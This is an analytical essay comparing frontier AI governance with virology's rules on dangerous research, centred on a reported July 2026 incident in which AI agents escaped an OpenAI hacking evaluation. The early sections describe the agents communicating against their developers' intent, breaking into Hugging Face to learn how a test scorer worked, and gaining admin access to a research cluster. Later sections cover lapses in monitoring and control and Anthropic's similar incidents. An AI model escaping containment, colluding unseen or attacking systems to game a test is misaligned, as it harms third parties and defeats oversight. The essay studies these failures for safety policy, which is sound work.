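In July 2026 a dangerous-capability evaluation led to the sort of accident ARC's critics had feared. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

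Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

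OpenAI first said the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out, days earlier, how to produce the answers. But the agents believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not improve their scores. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

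Impossible tasks probably contributed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its internal messaging. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected. It locked away the main model responsible and paused reinforcement learning training on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

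The investigators had no access to the main model, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. The investigators acknowledged that they had considered how to avoid discouraging companies from inviting such investigations, but they stood by their conclusions.

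Cotra's personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) went further than the joint report. She considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a judgement about a trend, and the agents' narrow goal counts somewhat against it. They were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra replies that they could easily have hidden if human investigators had been their target.

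The accident drew criticism from people who already had views about virology. In August, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* cited the virus debate in calling for a more serious government response. Rasmussen's satire followed in October. By its end, four laboratories have admitted leaks, and the fictional public, which at first wanted only an investigation, wants regulation.

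Her claim that virologists work under stricter rules is strongest on reporting, because institutions must immediately report even potential exposures in high-containment work to NIH. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Her broader contrast is too simple, because American rules still barely cover privately funded virology. The infection metaphor is also misleading, because the servers that OpenAI's agents broke into did not go on to produce new agents.

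### Whether the testing or the containment was at fault

The models already had their dangerous abilities before the evaluation. OpenAI found that models had increasingly probed its systems and communicated without authorisation during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Agents first reached the internet without permission in May, during training. CyberScoop's report on OpenAI's findings describes a failure of alignment as much as of security. For the evaluation, OpenAI then removed safeguards from these models and told them to hack, which was like opening a safety cabinet that already held a dangerous microbe.

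This supports Christiano's view that training carries more risk than testing, but weakens his comparison with deployment. In 2023 a researcher watched every step of the test, while the public was about to get GPT-4 with no such supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI's customers had better-protected models than its testers did. The company later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

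Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, made the case against testing by asking how risky such tests must be if nobody can set them up in any other way. Her question is harder to answer for the main model because OpenAI never intended to release it. Testing it could inform research or the safeguards for later models, but not a decision about whether to release it.

It was probably not the only way, though. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity specialist, blamed OpenAI for giving a hacking agent indirect access to the internet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why the company had not unplugged the machines. OpenAI says it had tested the barrier and that the agents got through by finding flaws nobody knew about. But the barrier included a service connected to the internet,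 which a more cautious design could have avoided.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI was also not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on this evaluation. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Together, these failures make poor containment a better explanation of the breach than anything inherent in testing.

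The incident is also an argument for more testing of whether models behave as intended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from testing what a model can enable someone to do. ExploitGym measured hacking ability, and OpenAI learned by accident how its agents behave when a task looks impossible. METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate what caused the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

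OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This test has to try to elicit what the agents did in July, so it needs stronger containment than the original evaluation had. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in evaluations that give them tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

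## Whether moratoria, review boards and containment levels would work for AI

### Moratoria

Virology's moratoria depended on the field being small and having few funders. Thirty-nine researchers, including the leaders of both ferret teams, agreed to the voluntary pause of 2012, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. For the 2014 pause, the US government only had to withhold grants, which required no new law or inspectors. That pause also affected few projects. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) counted 18, compared with more than 250 active NIH projects that had influenza, SARS, MERS or coronavirus in their titles.

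Frontier AI is mostly privately funded, so governments have no grants to withhold. The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause voluntarily for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not commit to a pause. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google announced Gemini in December. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that year.

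The letter may have had more effect on politics. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Campaigners now want a longer and more specific moratorium. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, argues that governments should do this by treaty. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hunt cites arms agreements as precedents, including the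 Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention is a better model than virology in one respect, because its inspectors visit private chemical plants. But chemical companies lost very little by giving up weapons, whereas AI companies would have to give up the product they are racing to build.

The most detailed proposed substitute for grants is control of computer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of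 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, outside a monitored site. At realistic speeds, that many chips would need several years to reach the upper limit.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the upper limit would allow. Intelligence agencies would track down existing chips, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to them. Scher and colleagues think these measures are necessary because a pause by one country would achieve little. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

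Chips are a reasonable replacement for grants as a point of control, since frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies make them. But better algorithms steadily make models more capable with the same amount of computation, so limiting chips is not enough. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for any of these measures does not yet exist.

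### Review before the work starts

A virology review committee has leverage because the applicant needs the funding. In 2023 several people proposed licences that would give AI regulators similar leverage. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. Congress enacted neither proposal.

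Opponents of licensing feared that it would protect the companies already in the lead. Scher and colleagues worry instead that a regulator would not know what to require, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system with human values. This concern applies less to current models, since an agency could at least test them for known dangers such as hacking ability.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, tried to apply the rules on dual-use research of concern to AI. They took seven outcomes that an American advisory board listed in 2007, which reappear almost word for word in the US policy of 2026, and rewrote each one for language models. For example, an organism's ability to defeat a vaccine became the models' ability to outpace watermarks and fact-checking tools. A wider host range became the falling cost of building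 a model, which lets more people misuse one. They concluded that research on powerful generative AI should count as dual-use research of concern. They recommended standard tests for abuse, independent human testers and rules for sharing responsibility between developers and users, rather than prohibition.

In biology, the list picks out a few projects from a large field, but every large language model fits all seven categories in the AI version, so a committee could not use them to choose between proposals. Some of the outcomes in the AI version are also not properties of the model. A virologist can compare the host range of an altered virus with that of its parent, but the price of a model depends on the market.

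A list of forbidden outcomes for AI would work better if it named specific abilities, but it would still be harder to apply than virology's, because the harm from a model depends heavily on who uses it and why. Developers also cannot fully predict a model's abilities before training, so the list would serve mainly to test existing models, too late for a review committee to assess the work in advance.

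Grinbaum and Adomaitis also concede that the usual tools of dual-use policy apply to publicly funded research, and that the benefits of a model with no specific purpose are hard to assess. They note that the biological guidelines asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", which few could do in practice. In their view, the remaining value of calling the work dual-use is partly symbolic, because it would show that politicians recognise its importance.

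The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body enforcement powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers come from the AI Act, which applies to models that companies put on the market and exempts the research, testing and development that happen before then. In virology, by contrast, the research gets special review, and any product that results gets ordinary regulation.

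The Act's research exemption became important after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. A counterargument is that it excludes testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters seem to have had planned trials in mind, not accidents. If the lawyers are right, the Act would barely apply to a case like the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model responsible.

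Anthropic has voluntarily accepted a form of review. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The three reviewers, all from METR, thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

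The terms have since improved. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But it kept the right to redact. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

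Some secrecy of this kind would remain under a public body, because the new American review body for pathogens will also omit confidential business information from its annual reports. A larger difference is that METR cannot stop anything and assesses models that Anthropic has already trained and is using. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that evaluators should review a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model at its release. This suits companies that use powerful models internally for months, but it is even less like virology's practice of judging one proposed experiment at a time.

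### The number a review board would need

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted reviewers to calculate risk instead of accepting assurances that a laboratory was safe. In their example, they multiplied three quantities to estimate the risk from a bird flu virus altered to spread between people.

One estimate of the chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year multiplies two probabilities. The first is the chance that a worker becomes infected. American BSL-3 laboratories had reported 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. The second is the chance that the infection spreads out of control, which simple models put between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.01% to 0.1%.

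The paper's death toll estimate assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected, which comes to between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The paper printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which later needed correction. Multiplying the deaths by the chance of a pandemic gives about 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory does such work.

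Fouchier, who had led the Rotterdam ferret experiments, replied in 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He began with the same American records but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore put the risk below 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He divided this by 10 for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions, then cut it by 65% for vaccination and by a further 80% for antiviral drugs. The result was below 1 in 10 million per worker per year, or 1 in a million for a laboratory of ten people.

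He further reduced his estimate of the chance of spread, dividing it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because of quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets rather than humans.

| Yearly estimate for one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | below 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
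| Chance of uncontrolled spread | 0.01% to 0.1% | less than once in 33 billion years |

The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called the division by 10 arbitrary and argued that Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, since many of the workers in the accident records already had such protection. They thought treatment would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and only if someone noticed the infection in time. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't prove much either, because by the usual statistical rule it is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%, which is close to the figure they had started with.

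Their criticisms are mostly convincing, and a later assessment was much closer to their position. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. That range is still fiftyfold, but a committee could use it.

For an AI training run, a board could begin to estimate only the first term, the chance of an escape. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. It missed the fourth and discovered it later, while gathering transcripts for METR. A search of 481 million transcripts of many kinds then found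 no other case as serious, so the rate for all four cases is about one in 120 million. The rate changes by a factor of more than 2,000 depending on the denominator, much as laboratory-years and worker-years gave different answers for influenza. Past rates may also be a less reliable guide for AI than for viruses, because a more capable model may be better at escaping.

There is no comparable data on how likely an escaped AI model is to spread. Epidemiologists could simulate an influenza outbreak because they had observed many real ones, but nobody has seen a model survive for long on stolen computers. The likely harm is just as uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite surveys in which many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Those answers are guesses at the result of the whole multiplication for all future AI combined, so a board could not use them to decide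 whether a particular training run should go ahead.

### Containment levels for a file

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL) modelled on biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of autonomy. Anthropic planned to define higher levels later, and promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. It first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

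The scheme now looks much less like biosafety. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and made regular risk reports the main instrument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses each threat in turn. On misalignment, it defends a chain of claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. Isolated test environments and protection against theft are now two parts of a larger argument.

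A laboratory can look up the usual containment for a known virus, but Anthropic has to judge for itself when a model has crossed a threshold. It also sometimes changes the thresholds, as it did between two of its reports for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

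The biological name was also slightly misleading. Biosafety is about accidents, while biosecurity is about theft and misuse. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had until then come into force mainly to deal with human misuse, which virologists would class as biosecurity even though the policy took its name from biosafety. The danger that a model might act against its developers, which is closer to a microbe escaping, was fully addressed only later.

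A thief can copy a model over a network and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Biosafety levels also depend on keeping the organism inside the lab, but companies build models for customers to use. ASL-3 therefore needed one set of rules to stop theft and another to limit what customers could do with the model.

Those limits stop working once a developer publishes the model file itself. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses and restored a modest part of the missing ability, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Biosafety levels don't have to contain organisms that labs have already distributed to anyone who wants them.

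Ordinary mistakes look much the same in both fields. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a partner's faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent out dangerous material, believing it was harmless. The barriers could not help because people were wrong about what was behind them. Virology's habits of checking and reporting would probably carry over to AI better than its numbered containment levels.

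### The exemption for computational research

The July 2026 US policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The prohibition can apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent. An interagency group will monitor work that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not withhold funding because of them.

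Critics can object that a policy acts late if it waits for the laboratory stage and the design is the hard part, and that a published design can reach laboratories that take no American money. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. It also describes a 2026 study in which novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

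The exemption can also be seen as sound, because a sequence on a computer cannot infect anyone. The same review calls DNA synthesis, which turns a digital design into a physical molecule, a critical control point. It found no published case of researchers making and testing a new human pathogen designed by AI. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses.

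For biology, the distinction is reasonable as long as DNA orders are screened well. Screening is currently weak. It has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can design sequences that work similarly but look different. In June 2026, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were among those who asked lawmakers to make screening mandatory.

The distinction between computational and laboratory work is much less reassuring for frontier models themselves. A designed virus has to be made in a laboratory before it can hurt anyone, and regulators can intervene at that stage. An AI agent that breaks into computers needs no laboratory, so a rule exempting purely computational work would exempt the software that does the damage.
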